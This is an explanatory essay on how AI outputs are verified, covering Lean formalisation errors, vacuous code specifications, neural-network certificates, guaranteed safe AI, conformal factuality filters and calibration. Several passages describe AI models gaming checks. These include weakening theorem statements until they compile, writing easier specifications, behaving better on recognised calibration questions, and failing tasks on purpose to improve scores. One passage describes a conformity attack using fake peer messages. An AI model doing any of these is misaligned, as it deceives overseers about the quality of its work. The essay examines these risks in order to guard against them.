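Experts make these mistakes too. Browning and colleagues, a team that includes Kevin Buzzard, spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed every statement, but later audits by two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, exposed mistakes in 11 of the 50. In 7 other cases, the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team corrected everything before release, and nobody has reported another error since.

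An error rate of 22% after expert review is high, and these were mostly the easier cases. The journal published 207 papers in the period. The team rated 74 of them in the two hardest categories and formalised none of those, because Mathlib still lacks definitions that many of them need. Browning and colleagues also report that the Formal Conjectures collection, which they count at 3,604 formalised statements, had merged 511 corrections of misformalisations by 2 October 2026.

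Zhang and colleagues tested how well AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into code. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Their best system was an agent, built on GPT-5.2, that could search for definitions and see the compiler's error messages. It produced compiling code for 87.2% of the statements but acceptable translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges, and a majority of reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong.

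Giving the basic model access to the compiler's messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that were acceptable from 45 to 127. It also raised the number that compiled but did not pass the judges from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing until the error messages stop may eliminate the errors by changing what the theorem means, much as a model trained against a weak verifier learns to satisfy the verifier.

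Newer models seem much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 working without tools. It rejected 54 of the two models' translations that compiled, but a closer review by other AI models classified only 4 as translation errors. The rest came mainly from misjudgements by GPT-5.2 or from defective textbook statements.

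The drop in the error rate explains this reversal. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, and it checks 1,000 translations that compile. If 30% of them are wrong, the judge rejects 270 bad translations and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are justified. If only 1% are wrong, it rejects 9 bad translations and 99 good ones, so only 8% of its rejections are justified. A judge that was adequate for last year's models can therefore become nearly useless for finding errors in this year's.

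Those results do not give an error rate for the new models. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus 5.5 did the first stage of the review, including the review of its own work. The textbooks are public and may have been in the training data, and their statements are easier than research statements. *FormalTCS* (2026), which tests models on research in theoretical computer science, found that translating a paper's theorems was more prone than generating complete proofs to errors that needed expert correction.

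### Comparing one formal statement with another

A new formal version of a statement can be tested more rigorously when someone already has a trusted one to compare it with. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemantEq* why having a program prove that the two versions imply each other is far too weak a test. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean, because Mathlib proves both. To show that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and prove the second directly. The test also gets worse as provers improve, because a stronger prover can do this for more pairs of unrelated theorems.

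SemantEq allows one statement to be turned into the other only by logical rearrangement, rewriting with equations or equivalences from the library, changes of variables, and certain simple weakenings, such as dropping one half of "P and Q". A chain of these steps must lead from the first statement to the second, and another must lead back. The software identifies the steps a proof used by inspecting its proof term.

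On a standard test set, every pair that SemantEq's search program accepted was equivalent, and it found 65.6% of the equivalent pairs. An earlier method, BEq+, did nearly as well on this set, with 95.8% of its acceptances correct. But on 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to probe for weaknesses, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none. Li and colleagues also let a language model write the proofs and audited the results, which raised the share of equivalent pairs found to 81.1% on another set, with no false acceptances among 104 non-equivalent pairs. The method looks sound on the evidence so far, but it is clearly incomplete.

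This check still depends on the trusted version, and a translation that copies a mistake from that version will pass. The Formal Conjectures project tries to expose such mistakes by proving simple facts about its definitions, and it had 2,144 of these test statements. It also runs automatic provers on the collection and treats a surprising proof or disproof as a possible sign of a mistranslation. A prover would probably disprove the matrix statement above, because a search for counterexamples would soon reach the zero matrix. But these tests can find only the discrepancies that a person or a prover looks for.

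### Software that meets the wrong specification

Programmers have long had the same problem. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that the output is sorted, meaning that no number is larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and its proof would be short and correct, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

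The company might add that every number in the output must come from the input, but the empty list also meets that requirement. Requiring every input number to appear in the output rules out the empty list, but for the input [3, 1, 3], a program could still return [1, 3], which is missing a 3. The specification has to require each number to occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Every input then has exactly one correct output, which for [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3].

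Even this specification covers only what the program returns. A program that tried every possible ordering until it found a sorted one would satisfy it, although a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings. And if the company later uses the program to sort customer records by surname, the specification no longer determines a single output, because two customers called Smith could come out in either order.

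*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI-written code can pass verification against a specification that doesn't capture what the code is supposed to do. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. The verifier therefore accepts a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

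They also used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a code-generation pipeline that another group had published in 2025. The pipeline writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On a well-known set of coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when a program finishes. For these programs, the verifier had checked such things as whether they terminate, but not whether they solve the task. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that used a definition from a separate specification.

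Vempaty and colleagues qualify the 1.9% figure by noting that a program without such a reference may still have a meaningful postcondition of its own, and that the original pipeline did not ask for postconditions. They criticize the habit of reporting verifier acceptance as a single score. In their own pipeline, every verified program has a postcondition tied to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were right, the specifications most likely left out part of what the tasks required.

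### How well do AI systems write verified code?

*VeriContest* (2026) tests models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs for competitive-programming problems in Rust. In May 2026 the strongest model tested wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, correct specifications for 57.2% and acceptable proofs for 13.8%. It completed all three together for 6.8%. Results also vary with the verification language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a benchmark on which unmodified language models verified 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean.

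The proof figures will probably soon be out of date. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) calls code generation almost solved and targets proofs as the bottleneck. AI systems have learned to prove theorems in Lean so quickly that it would be surprising if proofs about short programs stayed difficult for much longer.

A weak specification is harder to notice than a failed proof, and better proof-writing doesn't fix it. When an AI fails to find a proof, the verifier rejects the program and the user knows that something is missing, but a program with too weak a specification passes without any such warning. An AI that writes the code, the specification and the proof can also make its own task easier by requiring less of the program, whether or not it means to. A user who reads only one of the three should therefore read the specification, ideally one that somebody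 settled before the AI started on the code.

### A verified program with two bugs

In slides from June 2026, the developers of Lean (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed its test suite and proved the code correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing data and then decompressing the result returns the original data. Users of a compression library want this, but a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't show by itself that files get smaller. Evidence for the rest of the library's expected behavior has to come from the test suite and the project's other proofs.

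kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author set a Claude agent to attack the program. He first removed the proofs and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to see whether it fails. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, which is an impressive result for software of this kind. It had also found two bugs elsewhere.

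One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no proof covered. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the program used that number without checking it. If a 156-byte file gave the size as several exabytes, the program would crash when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if a file gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, but the program proceeds as if it had n, and data from the file can overwrite other parts of memory. Attackers often look for this sort of flaw. When the post appeared, the flaw affected every released version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

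The archive reader bug was in code that the proofs did not cover. A developer could have covered it by stating and proving that the program never accepts a file's stated size without checking it. No theorem about the Lean code could have exposed the runtime bug, because the runtime was part of the trusted base and every such theorem assumes that it works correctly.

Earlier studies found the same pattern. A 2011 study, described on kirancodes.me, used a testing tool called CSmith and found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages of the C compiler CompCert, but some in its unverified front end. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues studied bugs in formally verified distributed systems, where several computers cooperate over a network, and traced them largely to mistaken assumptions about the unverified parts. Verification seems to work for the code it covers, and the remaining bugs tend to come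 from unverified code or from assumptions about it.

### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

A neural network is also a program, and once it has been trained, people can prove things about its calculation. For example, a toy network might have one input, x, and one output, the score 2x − 0.5, and report a pedestrian when the score is positive. If x is 0.5 for a camera image, an engineer might want to know whether changing x by up to 0.1 could change the verdict. Across that range, x runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so 2x runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and the score from 0.3 to 0.7. The score is always positive, so no disturbance of that size can change the verdict. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing them one by one cannot do.

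Real networks have many intermediate values that depend on the same inputs, which makes the method less precise. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network computes 2x in one place and x in another, then combines them into the score 2x − x − 0.3. The score equals x − 0.3, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so it is always positive. But a program that tracks only the ranges has 0.8 to 1.2 for 2x and 0.4 to 0.6 for x. It has to allow for the smallest value of one occurring with the largest value of the other, so it calculates a range of −0.1 to 0.5 for the score. It therefore can't certify that the score is always positive, even though this is true. The method is sound but incomplete, and more precise methods take more computing time.

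The proof establishes that inputs near 0.5 get the same verdict as 0.5, not that the network recognises pedestrians. If the verdict at 0.5 is wrong, nearby inputs get the same wrong verdict. For example, a network that classifies an image of a lamp post as "pedestrian" could have an excellent robustness certificate for that image.

To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, someone would need a specification of which images show one. A range of pixel values around one photograph isn't enough, because two photographs of the same woman, one in a raincoat and one pushing a bicycle, can differ in nearly every pixel. People train networks for tasks like this largely because they can't write the specification. If they could write it as a precise rule, engineers could use the rule directly and would hardly need the network. Engineers can instead measure how often the network is right on images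 that people have labelled, which gives evidence of recognition but doesn't prove it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending formal guarantees from programs to the effects AI systems have in the world. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. ARIA, a British research funding agency, set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to develop this approach.

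For example, the world model for a car's brakes might be the rule that a car moving at speed v, which slows at a constant rate a, stops after a distance of v²/2a. The specification is that the car stops before it reaches an obstacle. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. If the software always brakes at once when an obstacle is 30 metres away, a verifier can prove that the car meets the specification. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only half that rate. The car would then need 50 metres and would hit the obstacle, even though the proof contains no error.

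Andrew Dickson objects to such proposals. He argues that proofs are about systems of symbols and that whether a model fits the world is always an estimate, so a proof that depends on the model can't give a stronger guarantee about the world than that estimate does. His example is the software of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software would not fail through certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars.

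Dickson thinks the difficulty is worst for the dangers people fear most. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading research group managed to simulate one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. He adds that even a perfect proof about a machine doesn't establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door.

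Defenders of the approach reply that Dickson has chosen needlessly ambitious targets. They argue that engineers can stop a DNA synthesiser from making smallpox without simulating a human body. The machine could refuse any order that matches a list of known pathogens, and they can specify and prove that its software does this. Defenders have suggested similarly narrow guarantees that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, and that hardware erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it. Dalrymple and colleagues also wrote about keeping risk below a conservative bound, which is a weaker claim than saying nothing can go wrong.

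The reply is convincing as a defence of useful engineering, but it gives up some of what made the proposal attractive. "This machine will not make anything on the list" is provable partly because it is a weaker claim than "this machine will not make anything dangerous". The machine could make a new pathogen, or one that differs slightly from every entry, without violating the proved statement. The specification is incomplete, as in the sorting problem, but here nobody knows how to complete it. The guarantee about tampering also depends on sensors and materials behaving as their makers expect, which is an empirical claim.

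The proofs are still useful despite Dickson's argument. An engineer can replace the single braking rate with a range, say 3 to 9 metres per second squared, and prove that the car stops in time at every rate in that range. At the weakest braking, the car needs about 67 metres to stop, so the software has to react much earlier, but the proof then covers wet roads as well as dry ones. This leaves one claim about the world unproved, that the brakes will always achieve at least the lowest rate. That claim is far easier to examine than the behaviour of the whole car, but the only way to find out how often it fails is to measure braking on real roads, including icy ones.

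## Can statistics guarantee that an AI's factual claims are true?

Suppose an engineer tests a car's brakes on 300 randomly chosen stretches of road, and they slow the car quickly enough every time. The brakes may still fail occasionally, but the tests would probably have exposed a common failure. If the brakes fail with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally set the upper bound on p at the value where this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, and for 300 tests without a failure it gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

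### What a run of clean tests shows

The same arithmetic works for factual claims. If someone draws 300 of a chatbot's answers at random, checks them and finds no errors, they can state with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of its answers are wrong. The 95% describes the method, which has at most about a 5% chance of setting the bound below the chatbot's true error rate, whatever that rate is.

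This bound holds only if the tester runs the test once and reports the result either way. A chatbot with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. A company that tests 20 versions with that error rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one error-free run, and if it publishes only that one, the evidence is much weaker than it looks. The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of the same 30 questions may give little more evidence than 30 tests, for which the bound is 10%. Bounding the error rate at one in a million would require checking about three million answers without finding an error, so the method is of little use for very rare failures.

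Even a well-run test establishes only a rate over a population of answers and, like any track record, doesn't identify the wrong ones. A patient who asks about one drug gets one answer, which is either right or wrong. (Courts are wary of deciding individual cases on bare statistics for a related reason.)

### Deleting the doubtful claims

Longer chatbot answers would seldom pass a test that allows no errors. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 write short biographies and found that fewer than a third were free of unsupported statements. They proposed deleting the most doubtful statements until the answers met a chosen standard. Their method, conformal factuality, applies conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching a guaranteed error rate to a prediction system's output without knowing how the system works.

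The method first splits an answer into sub-claims, each a single checkable statement. It then scores each sub-claim, and the score should be higher for statements that are more likely to be true. The scoring method that worked best in the 2024 experiments was to have GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers contained the sub-claim.

To choose a score threshold, someone labels every sub-claim in a set of past answers, called the calibration set, as supported or unsupported. Suppose one of these answers states that Abraham Lincoln was the sixteenth president (score 0.95), that he led the country through the Civil War (0.9) and that he was born in Idaho (0.4). The last claim is false, because he was born in Kentucky. Deleting every claim that scores 0.4 or less would leave only true ones, so this answer needs a threshold of 0.4. In general, the threshold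 an answer needs is the score of its highest-scoring false sub-claim, or zero if it has none.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 answers and the user accepts a 10% error level. The user ranks the 99 thresholds from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.7. In each later answer, the system deletes every sub-claim that scores 0.7 or less and joins the rest.

A counting argument explains the choice of the 90th smallest threshold. A new answer also needs a threshold, which is unknown because nobody has labelled that answer. If the new question is of the same sort as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the original 99, so the filter removes every false sub-claim. The filtered answer therefore has a 90% chance of containing no false statements.

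For n labelled answers and an error level α, the rule is to take the threshold ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that a filtered answer is then clean with probability at least 1 − α and, under mild conditions, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 answers and a 10% error level, these bounds are 90% and 91%.

The argument holds even if the scores are random, but the threshold would then have to be so high that it removed almost every sub-claim. With their scores, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of clean biographies to about 80% while keeping around half of the sub-claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share of clean answers rose from 78% to 93%, and about a quarter of the sub-claims were removed.

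### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The 90% is an average over all possible calibration sets. A real user has only one, and if its answers happen to be unusually easy to filter, the threshold will be too low. Coverage is the share of new cases in which the method succeeds, which here means that the filtered answer is clean. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the coverage for one fixed calibration set is some number near 90%, and that these numbers follow a beta distribution across calibration sets. The variance of that distribution is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). With n = 99 answers and an error level of α = 10%, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets would give coverage below 85%.

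With 1,000 labelled answers, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 per task. They repeatedly calibrated on a random 25 and tested on the other 25, and the results had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test used so few answers.

Nine labelled answers are enough for a formal 90% guarantee, since the rule then takes the largest of the nine thresholds, but about 13% of such sets would give coverage below 80%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the general point that the standard guarantee controls only the mean coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail of that distribution determines how often a set gives low coverage. The number of labelled answers therefore matters when judging a 90% guarantee.

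### Groups with worse coverage

Coverage is also an average over questions, so a method can reach its overall target and still fail for a particular group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the extreme example of a method that has exactly 90% coverage because it always succeeds for group A, which is 90% of the population, and always fails for group B.

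*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem on answers to medical questions. With a coverage target of 80%, Mohri and Hashimoto's method achieved 80% overall, but coverage was 84% for the answers with the lowest risk of false claims and only 73% for those with the highest.

To fix this, they calibrate a separate threshold for each group, using only labelled answers from that group. This brought coverage to between 79% and 80% in all three risk groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also reports more reliable results for subgroups, using a threshold that varies with features of the input.

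However, someone has to choose the groups in advance, and each group needs enough labelled answers. A threshold that works for elderly patients as a whole may fail for elderly patients with kidney disease, and dividing the groups further eventually leaves too few labelled answers in each. No version of the method can avoid this problem completely, because no guarantee can hold for every individual input without further assumptions.

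### Answers with nothing left

A filter can meet any target by deleting every claim, because an empty answer contains no false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that their guarantee allows this. In medical tests by Noh and colleagues, Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept 6% of the claims at an 80% target and 2% at a 90% target, while Noh and colleagues' method kept 71% and 50%. The newer method combines scores from three language models and bases its cut-off on the scores of all the claims kept, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's cut-off depends on the highest-scoring false claim.

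Counting empty answers as error-free also inflates the percentage. Suppose a filter leaves 80 of 100 answers empty, and 10 of the other 20 contain an error. The filter has met its 90% target, because only 10 of the 100 answers contain an error, but half of the 20 answers that anybody would use are wrong.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting how many answers still have any content after filtering, how many of those answers are correct, and whether the remaining content is enough to answer the question. In tests on systems that give the model reference material, high factuality targets often left little or nothing useful.

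With a better score, fewer answers are deleted entirely. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters image descriptions written by models that can process both pictures and text. For one of the models, an earlier method deleted the whole description in 57% of cases. *IntroConformal* reduced this to 25% by asking the same model whether each statement was true and using the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. The guarantee is weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's, because it limits the average share of false claims among those kept and doesn't require a whole answer to be free of them. The target was 10%, but after correcting for the many thresholds tried, the paper could only guarantee a limit of 17%.

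Deleting a statement can also make an accurate answer misleading. An answer might correctly say that a court convicted someone of fraud and that an appeal court overturned the conviction. If only the first statement scores above the threshold, the filter will delete the second, and the reader will wrongly think the conviction stands. The filter would still count this answer as a success, because the remaining statement is true.

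### Changed questions and hostile messages

The counting argument works only if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from the same source are exchangeable, provided the same system answers and scores them all. They stop being exchangeable if a hospital calibrates a chatbot on questions from doctors and then opens it to patients.

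Noh and colleagues tested this by calibrating on mostly accurate medical answers and testing on answers with more errors. Even with separate thresholds for each risk group, coverage fell below the 80% target, to 68%, 65% and 77% in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups. They then estimated how much more common each kind of answer was in the new data and resampled the calibration set to match, which changed coverage to 76%, 84% and 75%. The correction brought the low- and medium-risk groups closer to the target but moved the high-risk group slightly further from it, and it requires some data from the new setting.

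Changing the model can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using labelled claims written by GPT-4. The share of clean answers could then fall below the target, most severely on mathematics problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the filter then left far more answers empty. As Atabuzzaman and colleagues point out, the guarantee assumes a fixed model, so any update requires a new calibration. Developers update their models often enough that this adds substantial work.

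An attacker can break exchangeability without changing the questions. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) applied the ordinary form of conformal prediction to multiple-choice questions. This method returns a set of options that should contain the right one with a stated probability. They calibrated it on four small open models answering alone, then showed the models the same questions with messages from invented colleagues who all supported the same wrong option ("Mary: I think this answer is (B)"). The share of sets that contained the right option fell from 90% to 74%.

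Someone who monitored only average coverage could miss most of the damage. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked every question, overall coverage was 76%, but coverage on a vulnerable group of low-confidence questions fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could also target only the 10% of questions the system was least confident about, without knowing any of the answers. Coverage on those questions then fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. Raising the coverage target to 95% roughly halved the shortfall in the vulnerable group.

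The four models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a frontier model might resist this kind of pressure better. But size alone does not obviously help, since a 32-billion-parameter model that Hu and Su tried did worse than three of the four.

Conformal methods therefore offer limited protection against a system that might be trying to deceive. Their guarantee holds even if the scores are arbitrarily or deliberately bad, as long as the system behaves the same way on the calibration questions and later ones. A system that could recognise the calibration questions and behave better on them would make the guarantee worthless, and the calibration data would not reveal this. Interactive proofs avoid this weakness because they must be sound against every prover.

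### Who labelled the answers?

Conformal factuality guarantees agreement with the labels in the calibration set, so it guarantees truth only if those labels are correct. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in the labels that paid crowd workers had produced for earlier studies, so they labeled the answers themselves. They checked statements using Google and counted subjective ones as supported. A filtered biography could therefore call someone "an important novelist" and still count as factual, although no search could establish that claim.

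AI now does much of this labeling. For two of their three tasks, Atabuzzaman and colleagues used labels from GPT-5.4. One person reviewed 372 of the labels and agreed with 86%. If that person was right each time, about 14% of the reviewed labels were wrong, which is more than the filter's target error rate of 10%.

Random mistakes in the calibration labels are fairly harmless in the sense that they don't let more false claims through. Atabuzzaman and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the labels for one model and measured the results against the unaltered labels. With no flips, an average of 5.4% of the remaining claims in a description were false, and the filter removed every claim from 25% of the descriptions. With 15% of the labels flipped, fewer than 0.1% of the remaining claims were false, but the filter removed every claim from 77% of the descriptions. Some true claims with high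 scores were now labelled false, so the threshold had to rise to exclude them, which made the filter more cautious and much less useful.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model that writes the answers and the model that labels them both reproduce the same popular misconception. The false claim gets a high score because the first model repeats it every time, but it doesn't raise the threshold because the second model labels it true. If such shared misconceptions appear in 10% of answers, a nominal 90% guarantee could actually be as low as 80%, and testing more answers with labels from the same model would not reveal the problem. Somebody has to compare the claims with evidence from outside both models, which is also difficult.

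### What a stated probability is worth

A model can also attach a probability to each claim and let the user decide how to use it. These probabilities should at least be well calibrated, but calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half the statements on a test are true, a model that assigns each one a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help the user tell which statements are true.

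A better test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a claim a 70% probability scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has probability q of being true but states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

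Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. If the score were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from stating 70% but only 0.30 from stating 100%. Training a model on this rule would teach it to sound certain even when it should not be.

A good Brier score over hundreds of claims is therefore a reason to trust a forecaster on similar claims, but it can't verify a single forecast. If a claim marked "70%" turns out to be false, the forecast may still have been the best anyone could have made. If the claim turns out to be true, a reckless forecaster who said 100% gets a better score on it than a careful one who said 70%.

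The reasoning also assumes that forecasters can't influence the outcome. A model that predicts its own success could improve its score by deliberately failing at tasks it had said it would probably fail.

### How well calibrated are current models?

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as systematically overconfident. Its experiments suggest that the models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they express in words depends on a separate and almost unrelated signal. Adjusting the second signal to match the first made the stated confidence considerably more accurate. This could help developers, but a user who sees only the text can't make the adjustment.

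Frontier models do fairly well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, and two models achieved lower (better) Brier scores than the human tester. Larger models and those that used more reasoning effort were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next. The benchmark also does not test long answers, where false claims are hardest to notice.

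Some studies report overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on command-line tasks, defines it as the average stated confidence minus the average success rate. A model with an average stated confidence of 80% that completes 60% of its tasks is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This figure can hide large errors that cancel out. If a model assigns a 90% chance of success to half of its tasks and 10% to the other half, but completes half of each group, its overconfidence is zero, although its forecasts are useless for choosing between tasks. Its Brier score would be 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to every task.

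Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested forecasts on much harder material. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its forecasts were somewhat useful for ranking the problems. In a randomly chosen pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one would have the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

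That statistic depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it would be the same if every stated chance were 20 points too high. A mathematician could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which of the model's attempted proofs to check first, but would still have to check each one.

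## How can an empirical claim be tied to evidence?

Checking a claim about the world usually starts with a source. Suppose a chatbot writes that a drug lowered blood pressure by 10 points in adults under 60, and links to an article in a medical journal. A reader who doesn't trust the chatbot has to check whether the article exists, whether it reports this result, whether it is reliable, and whether the claim is true.

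Answering yes to one question doesn't answer the next. The article may exist but describe a trial in people over 60. It may contain exactly the finding the chatbot reports, but base it on 12 patients with no comparison group. Even a large, careful trial can give the wrong answer by chance. A claim with a dead link can still be true, so a failed citation removes a reason to believe the claim but doesn't show that it is false.

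*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether the model relied on that source when it wrote the claim. It cites work by Wallat and colleagues in which the model had not relied on the source for up to 57% of citations, which suggests that it wrote from memory and attached a source afterwards. Developers have good reason to care about this, but it matters much less for a certificate, which must be valid however the model arrived at the claim.

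### Does the source exist?

A program can usually check whether a cited web source exists by following the link. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems, most of them built on models from 2024 and 2025, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work, depending on the system. To separate invented addresses from pages that had disappeared, they looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. Between 3% and 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues count these as hallucinated, although a few may have been real pages that the archive never captured.

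Citing a dead link is a less serious version of citing an invented court case, and it is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a link-checking tool, the share of confirmed dead links in their answers fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. But a model that replaces a dead link with a live one may only have found a working page to attach to a sentence it had already written.

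### What splitting a sentence can lose

Automated checkers that compare answers with sources generally split each answer into separate claims, retrieve evidence for each claim, judge whether the evidence supports it, and report the result. Conformal filters also begin by splitting the answer into claims, so mistakes at that stage can affect their results too.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing tool extracts the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million and puts the date and the exclusion into separate claims. A checker that then finds a total including the overseas departments will reject the first claim, although the original sentence was right.

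For certification, the worse mistake is to approve a false sentence because its parts are true. A checker might split "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients under 60" into "the drug lowered blood pressure" and "the trial included patients under 60". If the trial also included older patients and the drug worked only in them, both parts are true but the original sentence is false. A checker that approves a sentence whenever all its parts pass is therefore unsound, even if it judges every part correctly.

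Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also add information that the original doesn't contain. In an example from *DecMetrics* (2025), "She held a role under John Major" becomes "She held a role in government" and "The role was under John Major". The original doesn't mention government, and she might have worked for Major's party. Many tools replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone, and a wrong guess about who "she" is produces a claim that isn't in the original.

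Liu and colleagues' program stores "France has a population of 64.5 million" as a core statement, attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers, and marks each component right or wrong. An answer containing this qualified statement and "France is located in Europe" has four components, so it would score 75% if only the date were wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, these scores had correlations of around 0.9 with human ratings.

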